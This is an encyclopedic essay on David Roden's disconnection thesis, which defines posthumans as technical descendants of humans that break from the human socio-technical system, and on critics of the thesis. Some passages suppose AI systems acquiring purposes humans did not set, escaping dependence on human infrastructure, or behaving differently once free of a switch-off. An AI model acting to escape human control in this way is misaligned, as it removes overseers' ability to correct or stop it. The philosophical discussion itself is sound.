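# David Roden's "The Disconnection Thesis" and its development in Posthuman Life

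## The question Roden's chapter set out to answer

The disconnection thesis defines the posthuman, the kind of being that might come after humanity. The British philosopher David Roden proposed it in a book chapter, *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), and developed it in *Posthuman Life* (2014). Under this definition, something that descends from humans by technical means stops being human once it can function outside the system of people and technology that produced it, whether or not it is clever, conscious or kind. Roden wanted the definition for an ethical purpose. If present technology might one day give rise to such beings, it would seem that the people developing it should judge whether that would be good or bad, and it is far from clear that they could.

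Roden taught philosophy at the Open University, Britain's distance-learning university. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as an associate lecturer there from 2002 to 2022, with two fixed-term lectureships during that time, and includes the philosophy of mind and the work of Jacques Derrida among his subjects. "The Disconnection Thesis" appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a Springer volume edited by Amnon Eden, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart. The book has a 2012 copyright date but came out in April 2013, so the chapter is cited under both years. The editors' overview distinguishes a scenario in which software improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence from one in which enhancement technologies turn humans into a posthuman race. Roden's chapter closes the part of the book on posthuman superintelligence, after essays on biological enhancement and on copying brains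 into computers. It fits there a little awkwardly, since an artificial intelligence can also be a posthuman in Roden's sense. Apart from the overview, Roden's chapter and Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox's are the only ones printed without a short response.

### Vinge's singularity and a weaker claim

Roden starts from Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge, a science-fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University, expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. It might come from computers that "wake up", large networks together with their users, very close links between people and machines, or biology.

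The central claim is that the new intelligence then takes over the research and speeds it up. It can research how to make something even more intelligent in less time, and the cycle repeats. Vinge compared the change to the arrival of human thought. Natural selection has to test its solutions in the world, whereas humans can work through a "what if" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A superhuman mind would be faster than humans by a similar margin. Existing models of the future stop working past that point, which Vinge called the singularity.

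The cycle needs a method of creating intelligence that is what Roden, following the philosopher David Chalmers, calls extendible, meaning that improving the method also improves the intelligence it produces. According to Roden, the only method now available for making a human-level mind from scratch is human reproduction. It is not extendible because, as Chalmers remarks, better sex does not produce more intelligent babies.

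Roden uses an assumption behind Vinge's forecast without endorsing or needing the forecast itself. The assumption is that work in nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science might generate forms of life significantly alien to humans. He calls this speculative posthumanism and claims only that "descendants of current humans could cease to be human" through "a history of technical alteration". "Could" here means metaphysically and technically possible, and Roden gives no date or probability. Besides children, "descendants" includes any synthetic organism, AI or uploaded mind (a person's mind transferred to a computer) that a technical process connects to the human world. The alteration may be of any kind and take any length of time.

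Roden bases even this modest claim on precedent. Natural selection has produced new forms of life before, including humans, and nothing suggests that new forms will stop appearing now. Roden allows that the novelty might come from "some combination of biological or technological factors". The precedent therefore supports the expectation that something new will appear eventually, but it does not show that technology will produce it, as speculative posthumanism requires.

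The distance between Roden's claim and Vinge's matters because philosophers have attacked Vinge's kind of claim hard. David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, takes aim at its assumptions about growth. The hypothesis, as he formulates it, needs the general intelligence of self-improving machines to grow at an accelerating rate, and to keep doing so until they exceed humans by orders of magnitude. In one model, due to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim that strong needs very strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect a slowdown:

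- Good ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014 the semiconductor industry kept up Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, only by pouring in labour and money while the productivity of its research fell eighteen-fold.
- A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's components can run faster and the rest cannot, the algorithm as a whole becomes at most ten times faster.
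- Hardware runs into physical limits, such as overheating and the size of atoms.
- Large increases in computing power have bought much smaller increases in performance. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing went with merely linear gains.

Against this, the evaluation group METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mainly because AI now helps with the research. *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), which Tom Davidson co-wrote, also gives critics such as Thorstad a philosophical answer. It separates a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one and finds the weak one much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety.

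Speculative posthumanism does not depend on the outcome of this dispute. Thorstad's objections all concern a rate of growth. He says they do not make an intelligence explosion physically impossible, and he grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence. Roden does not assume any particular rate. He writes that a break with humanity could happen gradually, and slowly compared with an individual lifetime, and that it need not involve anything more intelligent than a human being.

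Thorstad points out in his paper that the further off a danger is, the stronger the case for leaving it to later generations, who will know more and have more money to spend on it. Someone who accepts that posthumans are possible in some century or other could say the same about them. Unlike Vinge's story, this weaker claim gives no reason on its own to hurry.

### Alteration rather than enhancement

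Transhumanism is an ethical view and speculative posthumanism is not, though the two are easily confused because both concern what technology might make of people. Bostrom (2005), in *In defense of posthuman dignity*, describes transhumanists as wanting enhancement technologies to be widely available, with individuals free to decide which to use on themselves and parents normally free to choose them for their future children. Sorgner, in *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*, counts the desirability of becoming posthuman among the movement's key premises. Roden's claim does not include that premise, so people who dread posthumans can accept it as readily as people who long for them. Arguably, those who dread posthumans must accept it, since otherwise they would have nothing to dread.

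John Danaher, writing about *Posthuman Life* for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), identifies another difference between Roden and the transhumanists. Transhumanists mostly want more of what humanists already prize, such as reason, intelligence and autonomy, while Roden allows that technology might do away with the kind of subject who has those things. In this he has some sympathy with critical posthumanism, a movement in the humanities that disputes whether humans were ever the unified, self-governing subjects Descartes described. But Roden is writing about what might succeed humans, whereas critical posthumanists are writing about humans as they already are.

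This is why he writes "alteration" rather than "enhancement", the usual term in the literature. The rival account he has in mind is Bostrom's (2008) *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, which defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning a general, central capacity that greatly exceeds anything a current human could reach without new technology. Bostrom lists three: healthspan (the capacity to stay healthy and active), cognition, and emotion (the capacity to enjoy life and respond fittingly to events and other people).

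Bostrom does not define posthumans as good, and Roden does not accuse him of doing so. Bostrom says that some posthuman lives could be wretched, and defends only the claim that some would be very good and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people. Roden also concedes, with the bioethicist Allen Buchanan, that enhancing a capacity only makes it work more effectively, which may not improve its owner's welfare. But he objects that even this minimal notion of enhancement leaves out some ways of ceasing to be human, and he gives two examples.

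One is the Borg, the cyborgs of *Star Trek*. The Borg Collective gets its great intellectual and technical power by networking many drones, each of whom has lost the capacity for personal reflection and choice. Bostrom's posthumans, by contrast, would have these abilities in abundance.

In the other, less familiar example, people come to share what Roden calls "non-symbolic workspaces", media that support a rich form of thinking without language. Language might then fall out of use. Some philosophers, including Donald Davidson, hold that beliefs require language, because believing something requires grasping that one could be mistaken, and that takes practice in judging one's own and other people's beliefs in a shared language. If they are right, users of the workspaces would eventually stop having propositional attitudes, the states of mind whose content a sentence can express, such as the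 belief that snow is white. They would lose a capacity central to human life, but gain one that we do not yet have a concept for.

The Borg are the weaker example. Bostrom requires only one posthuman capacity, and the Collective plainly has one if it counts as a single being. The case does show that a posthuman whole can have parts that are worse off than any human. The workspace case is stronger because a capacity can greatly exceed the human maximum only on a scale where humans have a maximum, and a wholly new way of thinking might have no place on any such scale. Bostrom could reply that his list of capacities was never meant to be complete, but adding an unknown capacity to it would not supply the missing scale.

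Someone can also be posthuman by Bostrom's definition but not by Roden's. Bostrom imagines a person celebrating a 170th birthday in splendid health, inventing art forms and working for a voluntary organisation. By Roden's definition, that person remains human, however long they live, because they still depend on human society and contribute to it.

The drawback of this neutrality is that if any alteration can produce posthumans, a technical process that left people far less able than they are now might seem to count. Roden answers that such beings would be unlikely to manage on their own, outside the human system, though he admits that the possibility "cannot be entirely precluded".

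### The posthuman impasse

Posthumans may be possible, and they would not necessarily be an improvement. Roden considers two policies towards this prospect. People can account for posthumans by assessing the ethics of helping to bring them about, or they can discount them and consider only what technology will do to humans and their modestly enhanced relatives.

Accounting for posthumans looks like a duty, because humans will bring about whatever leads to them, the stakes for humans are very great, and people ought in general to assess what their actions may lead to, if only to avoid the worst. But humans may be unable to make this assessment. Posthumans might have thoughts that no human could follow, and experiences so foreign that no human could imagine their lives, let alone say whether they were worth living. Roden takes up Vinge's suggestion that richly connected minds might have no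 lasting sense of self. Such a being might be unable to experience itself as having a life that goes well or badly, and a liberal who values each person's capacity to form and pursue a conception of the good would have little basis for judging its life.

The chapter's main illustration comes from *Accelerando*, a novel by Charles Stross. In the book, human society gives way to Economics 2.0, a system that matches supply with demand too quickly for anyone who still has a "narrative chain" of personal consciousness to keep up. Software agents do the trading, and a log of bids and requests replaces the first-person point of view. Inhabited planets become raw material, and humans and their enhanced descendants both become redundant.

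Stross treats this as black comedy, and no reader doubts that it is dreadful, since an author can decide the moral character of an invented world. People who encountered a real one could not be so sure. Roden argues that if posthumans differed from humans as much as humans differ from other primates, nobody could assume that a world of posthumans without humans would be worse than a world of humans without posthumans.

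People can object to having their planet destroyed without knowing what it is like to be a trading algorithm. That objection seems right as a guide to policy, so people can still criticise Economics 2.0 despite the difficulty Roden describes. But the objection does not supply the comparison he is after, because a verdict based entirely on the harm to humans leaves out the posthumans. This is the policy of discounting, which Roden thinks irresponsible because it ignores what may be the largest consequence of present research. He calls the resulting problem "the posthuman impasse", in which accounting seems obligatory but may be impossible, and a responsible person cannot resort to discounting instead.

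How serious this problem is depends on how strange posthumans would be. Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* contains the same comparison with other primates, suggesting that humans may be no better placed to understand a posthuman life than chimpanzees are to understand a human one. He still thinks people can make out the "nearer shores" of posthumanity and find some of them attractive. That may well be true of the 170-year-old, but Economics 2.0 is much further from human life. Vinge's essay, from which Roden draws the problem, is less pessimistic about it than the line Roden quotes suggests. Vinge wrote that the new era would be "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil" because that frame suits separate, unchanging minds joined by low-bandwidth channels such as speech. He went on to say that other notions of ethics would apply, and had in mind I. J. Good's rule of treating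 one's inferiors as one would wish one's superiors to treat oneself.

One could avoid the problem by denying that posthumans are possible, but speculative posthumanism is hard to refute because it claims so little. It doesn't assume a particular rate of technological growth or predict when posthumans will appear. Roden instead proposes that we judge posthumans by helping to create some. Whether that makes sense depends on what it means to stop being human.

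## What disconnection means, in the chapter and in Posthuman Life

Roden defines posthumans as having left a system he calls the Wide Human. He uses "human" in two senses. Narrow humanity is the biological species *Homo sapiens*. Wide humanity, or the Wide Human, is a planet-wide system that includes the species together with its languages, tools, legal codes, cities, domestic animals and computer networks. Anything that depends on this system to keep functioning, and contributes to it to some degree, belongs to it and is a "wide human". People are human in both senses, but a toothbrush is human only in the wide sense, because it needs a person to use it and helps keep that person's teeth healthy.

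### The Wide Human and its descendants

Roden calls even a toothbrush human in a sense, because people and their techniques have shaped each other for a very long time. He draws on research into niche construction, in which a population changes its environment and thereby changes which of its own traits natural selection favours. After people took up dairy farming, which he dates to around 10,000 BC, adults who could digest milk had an advantage, so herders unintentionally caused genes for lactose tolerance to spread among their descendants. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon has proposed a similar history for language. Once early humans used symbols, those who could learn complex systems of symbols did better, so brains became better suited to language. Languages in turn had to be learnable by those brains.

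People and the systems they have created still depend on each other. Cities and financial markets would stop without people to run and repair them, and Roden compares people's role in such systems to that of an animal's vital organs. People have no inborn sense of very large numbers and can calculate with them only because they have learned numerals and routines such as long division.

These examples make a good case that tools and culture helped to form human bodies and abilities. They do not oblige anyone to call the whole system human, because one could equally say that humans are animals with a great deal of equipment. The Wide Human is better taken as a proposal about what to count, and its main merit is that it allows for descent by technical means. A purely biological notion of descent would leave out artificial intelligences and uploaded minds. Roden therefore counts something as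 a wide descendant of humans if it results from a technically mediated process, and the cause of that process is either

- a part of the Wide Human, whether biological, technological or a mixture, or
- another wide descendant.

The definition is recursive, meaning that one can apply it again to its own results. A machine designed by a machine that people designed is a wide descendant, and so is whatever it designs in turn. Wide descent is therefore very easy to come by (the toothbrush qualifies), and what makes a posthuman is the break. A wide descendant is posthuman if and only if

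- it has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration, or
- it is a wide descendant of such a being.

Without its clause about descendants, the disconnection thesis would count only the founding generation as posthuman, since their successors would never have belonged to the Wide Human and so could not cease to belong to it. Roden informally says that parts of this system go "feral" when they become able to function and replicate outside it. He thinks this has not happened yet. The move from hunting and gathering to settled life transformed the Wide Human, but it did not produce anything that could function and replicate outside it.

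Roden had earlier called the break "excision", in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* (2010). His 2011 abstract for the chapter, *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, used "disconnection thesis" for a different claim, that humans might be unable to understand posthuman lives or to judge them by human values. The abstract also mentioned splitting off, but as a restatement of that claim, whereas the chapter made it the thesis.

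The difference between independence and unintelligibility matters because either can occur without the other. A self-sufficient colony of uploaded people might be easy to talk to, while a trading program that nobody understands might depend entirely on its owners' electricity. In a passage quoted in *dark posthumanism the weird template* (2016), Roden later argued that things that exist independently of human minds may still be intelligible to them, and that the same goes for agents that act independently of humans. He also thinks that some posthumans could be impossible to interpret, but he needs separate arguments for that.

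### Doing without a human essence

The more familiar way to explain what would make someone stop being human is to look for an essential property, one that no human can lack. Anthropological essentialism is the view that there are such properties. If it is right, anyone who lost even one of them by technical means would be posthuman.

This view would also make posthumans easier to judge. Suppose humans are necessarily moral persons, able to deliberate and govern themselves. Losing these abilities would then be one way to become posthuman, and anyone who thinks moral status depends on them could immediately judge that change a loss. Roden calls this the apophatic method, after the theologians who describe God only by saying what God is not. He rejects it, although it offers a way out of the posthuman impasse.

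Roden argues against essences on the ground that the sciences seem to do without them. Scientists explain order by mechanisms that amplify or inhibit differences between particular things, as natural selection does. Roden adopts what the philosopher Manuel DeLanda calls a "flat ontology", in which the world contains only individuals. Some are far larger or longer-lived than others, but no higher tier of essences makes them what they are. Even a species is a single, scattered individual, with organisms as its parts rather than examples of a type. In his 2010 paper, Roden supports this view of species with the Darwinian point that selection can change a population only if it varies. The Wide Human is an individual of the same sort, with some non-biological parts, and a posthuman would split off from it much as a new species splits off from an old one.

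This has less force against philosophers whose idea of a human essence does not come from biology. In *The Concept of the Posthuman*, the Kantian philosopher Daryl Wennemann (2016) separates biological humanity from moral humanity, which is the class of persons. A robot could then be morally human without being biologically human. Evolutionary biology can do without this view, but that is no objection to it, because Wennemann is not trying to explain how humans evolved.

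Roden does not need to refute essentialism, and he says his thesis does not refute it. The thesis makes essences unnecessary, because leaving the Wide Human implies nothing about a thing's inner nature. Kasper Raus, reviewing *Posthuman Life* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, agrees that posthumans are possible whether or not humans have an essence. *Disconnection at the Limit* (Roden 2018) gives a more practical reason for leaving essences out, which is that nobody knows what the essential human nature is, if there is one. An essentialist could accept that disconnection is possible and important but still deny that it is what makes a being nonhuman.

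The bioethicist Nicholas Agar also tries to define posthumans without an essence. He borrows the biologist Ernst Mayr's account of species as populations that do not interbreed. Posthumans would arise only where radical enhancement had created reproductive barriers between enhanced people and everyone else. Roden objects that biotechnology can move genes between species, and that if this became routine alongside sexual reproduction, reproductive barriers would do much less to keep populations apart. Agar's test also doesn't apply to beings that do not reproduce sexually, which would include most of the candidates that interest Roden. These are good objections to a general definition, but interbreeding might still be a fair test for enhanced people.

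Roden keeps the structure of Agar's proposal but replaces interbreeding with taking part in a society. For example, the people who give up language for a shared non-linguistic medium might be unable to take part in the society of people who still used language, who would be equally unable to take part in theirs. The capacity for beliefs that a sentence can express would then act as a filter, much as incompatible sexual organs do between species, without being part of anyone's essence.

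A being therefore counts as posthuman because it is separate, however strange or familiar it is. If everybody adopted the non-linguistic medium together over a few centuries, the system of people and technology would still support itself with nobody outside it, so nobody would have disconnected. Rick Searle, in a review of the book called *The King of Weird Futures*, doubts for a related reason that disconnection is the right thing to look for. Isolation on islands made species diverge, but technology now develops everywhere at once, and Searle expects the most disruptive changes to come from inside the Wide Human, which has the resources to spread them. Roden could answer that he is only defining a kind of break and has not said it is the most likely source of strangeness. Even so, someone who fears losing what matters in human life might have most to fear from changes that leave everyone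 human by his definition.

### Pigs, worms and borderline cases

The formal definition refers only to ceasing to belong, whereas Roden's talk of going feral suggests a capacity to live independently. Usually these go together, but in some cases one occurs without the other.

Roden lists a pet pig among the wide humans. If it escapes and raises young in the woods, it is feral in the ordinary sense but not posthuman, because its escape did not result from technical alteration. A self-sufficient hermit remains human for the same reason. But a pig that could live wild only because someone had edited its genes for hardiness would meet every condition in the chapter, and so would its wild offspring if their birth counted as technically mediated. The pig would not need to be powerful, because power is not part of Roden's definition, although he speaks in the book of "powerful nonhuman agents".

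An artificial intelligence that still needs human-run power stations and chip factories has not disconnected, however clever it is. Roden said this of the AI of his day, which people had to build and maintain. Even a machine that governed people for centuries would remain a wide human as long as it needed their labour. In 2018 Roden introduced the thesis a little differently, by saying that posthumans could acquire purposes that humans had not set, but he also required that a posthuman "acts outside" the Wide Human. An AI running on rented servers might acquire such purposes, but it would not meet the second requirement. If new purposes were enough, disconnection could come much earlier than the chapter implies.

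A computer worm, a program that copies itself between computers on a network, is harder to classify. It depends completely on the Wide Human, because it can run only on computers that people have built and switched on. But a wide human must also contribute something, and a worm that merely clogs up networks contributes nothing, so under the chapter's literal wording it does not belong to the Wide Human.

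If a computer worm's author wrote it as a pest, it never belonged to the Wide Human, so it cannot have stopped belonging. But a programmer might write a useful tool for spreading updates through a company's computers, and a later change to the code might turn it into a pest that nobody controls. The tool would then have stopped belonging to the Wide Human because of a technical alteration, so it and all its copies would count as posthuman. Roden can hardly have meant this, since the worm would stop running if people switched off their computers.

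One repair would be to drop the condition about contributing, so that whatever depends on the Wide Human belongs to it. The worm would remain a wide human and, oddly, head lice would become wide humans too, but there would no longer be any doubt about newborn babies, who depend on others and do no work. The other repair is to leave the Wide Human as it is and write independence into the definition of a posthuman, which would make the worm neither a wide human nor a posthuman. This is probably closer to Roden's intention. He writes in the chapter that disconnection is defined by wide descent together with "functional and replicative independence", and his later wording, "acts outside", also excludes the worm. The abstract of the 2018 paper complicates this, because Roden there counts a robot as a wide human for as long as its existence depends on the functions it has for people, whereas a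 worm's survival does not depend on being useful to anyone.

The clause about descendants causes a different problem. Suppose posthumans build a machine that goes to live among people, takes a job and relies on the public electricity supply. It is posthuman because its makers were, and it is a wide human because it depends on the Wide Human and contributes to it. This is awkward because being posthuman was meant to be a way of no longer being human. Roden's 2018 version avoids the problem if read as requiring the being itself to act outside the Wide Human *now*. The machine would then stop being posthuman when it settled among people.

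So far each case has been treated as either disconnected or not, but Roden also says that disconnection may happen by degrees, as speciation does, and may remain partial. For example, some of the people who had given up language might keep a vestigial ability to converse with everyone else. Roden can treat disconnection both ways if belonging to the Wide Human is a matter of degree. A settlement that imports a tenth of its machine parts depends on human industry less than one that imports them all, and there need be no exact fraction at which it stops belonging to the Wide Human. "Posthuman" would then be a vague word with clear cases at either end, like "bald". But it would also be unclear whether the descendants of something that had half disconnected were posthuman.

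It is also unclear whether posthumans must live outside the system or only be able to. The chapter requires only that part of the Wide Human become "capable of going wild", while the 2018 definition concerns what a being now does. A machine that could power and repair itself but stayed plugged in for convenience would be posthuman by the chapter's test but not by the later one.

### Why only agents can disconnect

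*Posthuman Life* keeps the chapter's formal definition but adds that only agents can disconnect. By the chapter's definition alone, a phone left in a drawer after a software update made it unusable is posthuman, because it no longer contributes anything and a technical alteration is the reason. Roden explains that he added this requirement to exclude discarded phones, hulks and ruins, which do nothing for themselves once people stop using them.

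Wennemann, whose earlier book Roden discusses, holds that a true agent is a person, someone who can reflect, answer to reasons and belong to a moral community. By that standard any posthuman agent would have to be a social being and probably a user of language, even if it had a very odd body. Roden does not want to settle so much in advance, so in Posthuman Life he requires only some degree of what he calls functional autonomy. The minimal agent is a system that maintains itself, and its functional autonomy is its capacity to use the world to survive while becoming useful in turn to other things. Arthritis reduces a person's functional autonomy by restricting movement, and getting fitter or learning a skill increases it.

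Functional autonomy differs from independence from the Wide Human. Most people have a good deal of functional autonomy but would not survive long without farms and waterworks. Functional autonomy makes something a candidate for disconnection but does not show that it has disconnected.

The amendment excludes the phone, but "some degree" is a low bar. Plants maintain themselves, draw on their surroundings and feed other creatures. A crop that spread as a weed because of an added gene would seem to be an agent living outside the human system as a result of technical alteration. Roden could raise the bar to exclude it, but he would need a reason for where he set it. The obvious reasons, such as intelligence or consciousness, concern the inner nature that he wanted to leave open. He might do better to accept the weed as a posthuman of no great interest. That would be consistent, though "posthuman"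 would no longer pick out only beings whose arrival raises the ethical problem he began with.

Raus finds the account of agency too thin in another way. Roden's idea of an agent doesn't depend on human psychology, so even non-living things can qualify, but people also rely on ideas of agency when they hold one another responsible. Raus points out that posthumans could be agents without being moral agents, and wants more discussion of the difference. Raus adds that Roden's picture of morality, in which autonomous beings reflect on the principles they should act on, neglects moral motivation and emotion.

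Roden can accept the point about moral agents. He says in the 2018 paper that posthumans might have at least as much functional autonomy as humans and still be unable to answer to shared norms. The complaint about emotion matters less for the definition, because reflecting on principles is a feature of rational autonomy and functional autonomy does not require it. But Raus has found a real gap, since we can know that something can keep itself going without knowing whether it could be blamed or wronged.

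Roden himself makes the most severe criticism of the amendment. In 2018 he asks what it means, in the most general sense, for something to maintain itself. Animals maintain a bodily boundary or a core temperature, but posthumans might have no fixed limits of this kind. As an extreme case he imagines a being that could redesign any part of itself, and suggests that humans might be unable to recognise it as an agent. Denying that something is an agent because nobody can recognise it as one would make human recognition the standard for beings that may no longer belong to humanity. Roden concludes that no theory of agency is known to cover every agent, and that the disconnection thesis therefore has "no criteria for determining when disconnection occurs". In *Letters from the Ocean Terminus*, which mixes theory with fiction, he writes that the thesis "codifies current levels of ignorance".

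Roden also suspects that the Wide Human may be a reification, a loose collection that he has treated as a single thing because it is ours. This would be a fundamental problem for the thesis, which describes posthumans only by their relation to the Wide Human. He had already conceded in a 2015 interview, which Wennemann quotes, that his account is "human-relative" in this way.

Both criticisms seem to prove less than Roden thinks. People can trace what a particular machine depends on without knowing exactly where the Wide Human ends. They can also recognise some disconnections without a theory of every possible agent. If robots on the Moon mined their own materials, generated their own power and built their own replacements, it would be clear that they could manage without people. The criteria fail for the posthumans least like anything now alive, which are also the ones people would find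 hardest to judge.

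## The argument for creating posthumans in order to judge them

Roden's way out of the posthuman impasse is to postpone the judgement until there is something to judge. The argument at the end of his chapter has four steps:

1. People have an interest in evaluating the posthumans their technology might produce.
2. Nobody can know the morally important features of a disconnection before it happens, because disconnection is diachronically emergent.
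3. Nothing shows that humans would be unable in principle to interpret posthumans, so an evaluation might succeed once some exist.
4. People therefore have an interest in making posthumans or becoming posthuman themselves.

The first step is Roden's claim that we have a duty to account for posthumans. The purpose of doing so is to choose well, and the fourth step is hard to reconcile with that purpose.

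### What nobody can know in advance

Roden's case for the second step starts from feasibility. Controlled nuclear fusion may break no law of physics, but the only sure proof that people can build a reactor is a working model. Likewise, nobody has reliable grounds for calling a technology that might lead to disconnection a "feasible precursor" until someone builds a prototype, and by then the Wide Human may already be on the point of disconnection. Roden concludes that disconnection is probably diachronically emergent, meaning that it would result from a process over time and that nobody could infer it from the process's initial state.

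Roden takes the term "diachronic emergence" from Humphreys's *Computational and Conceptual Emergence* (2008), which distinguishes it from synchronic emergence, where a property exists at the same time as the smaller-scale facts it depends on. He cites Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) for the idea that one has to let the process run. Bedau calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the system's parts and the conditions acting on them, "but only by simulation", which means applying the rules step by step.

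Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. The R pentomino, a starting pattern of five living cells, grows so wildly that nobody can tell by looking whether it will grow for ever. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out is to run the rules. Running them shows that the pattern settles after 1,103 steps into an area of 51 by 109 cells.

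Bedau's account of weak emergence gives Roden less support than he needs. For Bedau, weak emergence depends on whether a derivation shorter than simulation exists, not on what people happen to know. If none exists, even a calculator of unlimited power would have to simulate. Roden's evidence that the relevant technologies are undeveloped shows only that people are ignorant about them.

Weak emergence is also very common, and often does not prevent useful predictions. Bedau accepts that a knife's ability to slice bread may well be weakly emergent from the behaviour of its molecules, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence* lists traffic jams as a standard example. People still know that the knife will cut and that rush hour will bring jams, because they have seen similar cases. An observer can learn about the Game of Life in the same way, by running many random starting patterns,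 measuring how often a "glider" (a small pattern that travels across the grid) soon appears, and stating the result as a law of probability. Roden accepts that once people have observed an emergent event, they can predict others of the same type from similar causes.

The real obstacle to foresight is therefore that the first disconnection would have no precedents. How much people could foresee depends on how strange the posthumans are. An uploaded person who left for a self-sufficient colony would probably keep human memories and attachments, so people could say a good deal about that life beforehand. People can also foresee that anything that maintains itself will need energy and materials, and may compete with humans for both. They could say much less about what it would be like, if it were like anything, to be a trading agent in Economics 2.0.

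In his 2011 abstract, Roden said that computer simulations good enough to anticipate a disconnection would themselves have "singularity-inducing potential", so they may not be a safe way to learn more about one. He left this point out of the chapter. A model detailed enough to reproduce a posthuman mind might itself be one. This is a good reason to distrust complete simulations, but people could still learn something from cruder models.

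The feasible precursor creates a more serious difficulty for the argument. Once a prototype exists, people know that disconnection is possible, but it has not yet happened. A prototype that still relies on human power stations and spare parts belongs to the Wide Human, so people could study it and perhaps switch it off. A gradual disconnection, which Roden allows for, would give them more time to do so. If the prototype already has the morally important features, people can learn about them without going through with the disconnection.

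The interval might be short, or people might not notice it. Kasper Raus, reviewing *Posthuman Life* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, takes one of the book's lessons to be that people may not realise they are crossing a bridge until they look back from the other side. A prototype under human control might also behave quite differently once free. These are reasons to look for precursors early and examine them carefully, but they don't make going further any wiser.

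### Whether humans could interpret posthumans

If posthumans were impossible to understand, creating them would reveal little about whether their lives were worth living. Roden argues in the chapter that there are no grounds for expecting them to be impossible to understand. He calls a being that humans could not interpret even in principle a "radical alien". He says that the inability to understand such a being would have to be part of the essence of human thinking, and he has rejected essences. He concludes that there is no defined set of things that humans cannot interpret.

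Roden allows that some posthumans might defeat every actual attempt to understand them. But the technology that produced them might also produce intermediaries, such as people who could think both in sentences and in a non-linguistic medium. "Posthuman Studies" could then become a field of research. He mentions Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which "applied theologians" at the edge of the Milky Way study godlike posthumans.

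The lack of a human essence is a weak reason to deny that human understanding has definite limits. The way brains work prevents any living person from memorising a million random digits in a second, whether or not humans have an essence. Limits on understanding might be just as firm. The argument would also prove too much, because if the lack of an essence left undefined what humans cannot interpret, it would also leave undefined what they can.

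Perhaps technology could remove such limits. In the 2011 abstract, Roden took the view that the only plausible necessary limits on human thought are those that the laws of nature place on any possible cognitive technology. But then "humans could interpret it" means only that somebody sufficiently altered could. In the chapter he concedes that anyone "not altered to an equivalent degree" might be unable to understand posthuman thinking. An interpreter altered that much might well be posthuman too, and everyone else would have to trust its interpretation.

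Having posthumans nearby also does not guarantee access to their experience. Raus compares them with the bat in Thomas Nagel's essay, an animal whose experience humans cannot access. People have lived alongside bats throughout history without learning what it is like to be one.

Roden needs only the modest claim that an evaluation might succeed, and these objections don't refute it. However, he has changed his mind more than once about whether posthumans might be beyond human understanding. In 2010 he held that they might be "unintelligible in human terms". In the chapter he found no grounds for believing in radical aliens, but in the later passage quoted in *dark posthumanism the weird template* he wrote that there is reason to believe "there might be radical aliens" among possible posthumans, a view he argued for in 2015. If the later view is right, creating posthumans would not allow us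 to evaluate the radically alien ones, which are the ones that made evaluation seem impossible.

### Learning from an irreversible act

The fourth step relies on the principle that anyone with an interest in evaluating something has an interest in creating the conditions for doing so. But people wanted to evaluate posthumans so that they could choose well whether to create them, and once posthumans exist, that choice has already been made. Finding out whether a mushroom is poisonous is likewise a poor reason to eat it.

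To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a disconnection has a 40% chance of going well, worth +100, and a 60% chance of going badly, worth −100. Suppose also that never creating posthumans is worth 0.

| Policy | If posthumans would be good (40%) | If they would be bad (60%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never create them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Create them irreversibly | +100 | −100 | −20 |
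| Find out first, then create them only if good | +100 | 0 | +40 |
| Run a trial and stop it if it goes badly | +100 | −10 | +34 |

Knowing the answer before deciding would raise the best available expected value from 0 to 40, so knowing in advance is worth 40. Creating posthumans irreversibly supplies the same knowledge, but too late to change the decision, so the knowledge adds nothing to the expected value of creating them, which remains −20. The same holds for other figures. With a 60% chance of success, creating posthumans would be worth +20 and might be a sensible gamble because of the better odds, but the prospect of learning would still add nothing.

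People could still use what they learn in a later decision. Suppose they will have a second chance to create posthumans of the same kind, with the same result as the first time. They would take it only if the first attempt had gone well, so it adds a 40% chance of 100, worth 40, to the −20 for the first attempt. The total is +20, which is better than never starting. Roden's reasoning can therefore work when cases repeat and people survive a failure with the power to refuse another attempt, but not when a disconnection might end humanity.

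The trial in the last row is attractive because people can stop it. But if the beings in the trial matter morally, shutting it down might amount to killing them, and a loss of 10 could be far too low.

### The precautionary objection

Roden considers the objection that caution should override the interest in evaluating posthumans. The precautionary principle has no standard wording, but every version places a greater burden of proof on those who favour an activity that might cause widespread harm than on those who oppose it. Anyone seeking disconnection would have to show that it will not go very wrong. If Roden is right about emergence, nobody can show this beforehand, so evaluating posthumans by creating them would appear wrong.

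His reply depends on how strict the principle is. The strictest version forbids any technical option whose long-range effects are at all uncertain. That rules out almost every decision about technology, including the decision to give up a technology, which might be disastrous for people who depend on it. A moderate version requires reasonable evidence of possible harm before anyone takes precautions, so that people can flag suspect research. But if disconnection is diachronically emergent, this evidence will not appear until disconnection is close.

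Roden compares the situation with nineteenth-century work on formal languages by logicians such as Boole and Frege. Modern programming languages build on that work, but forecasters at the time could not have predicted its enormous effects. He concludes that even cautious people must put themselves in a position to recognise the danger, and that trying to create posthumans, or to become posthuman, is compatible with a reasonable form of the principle.

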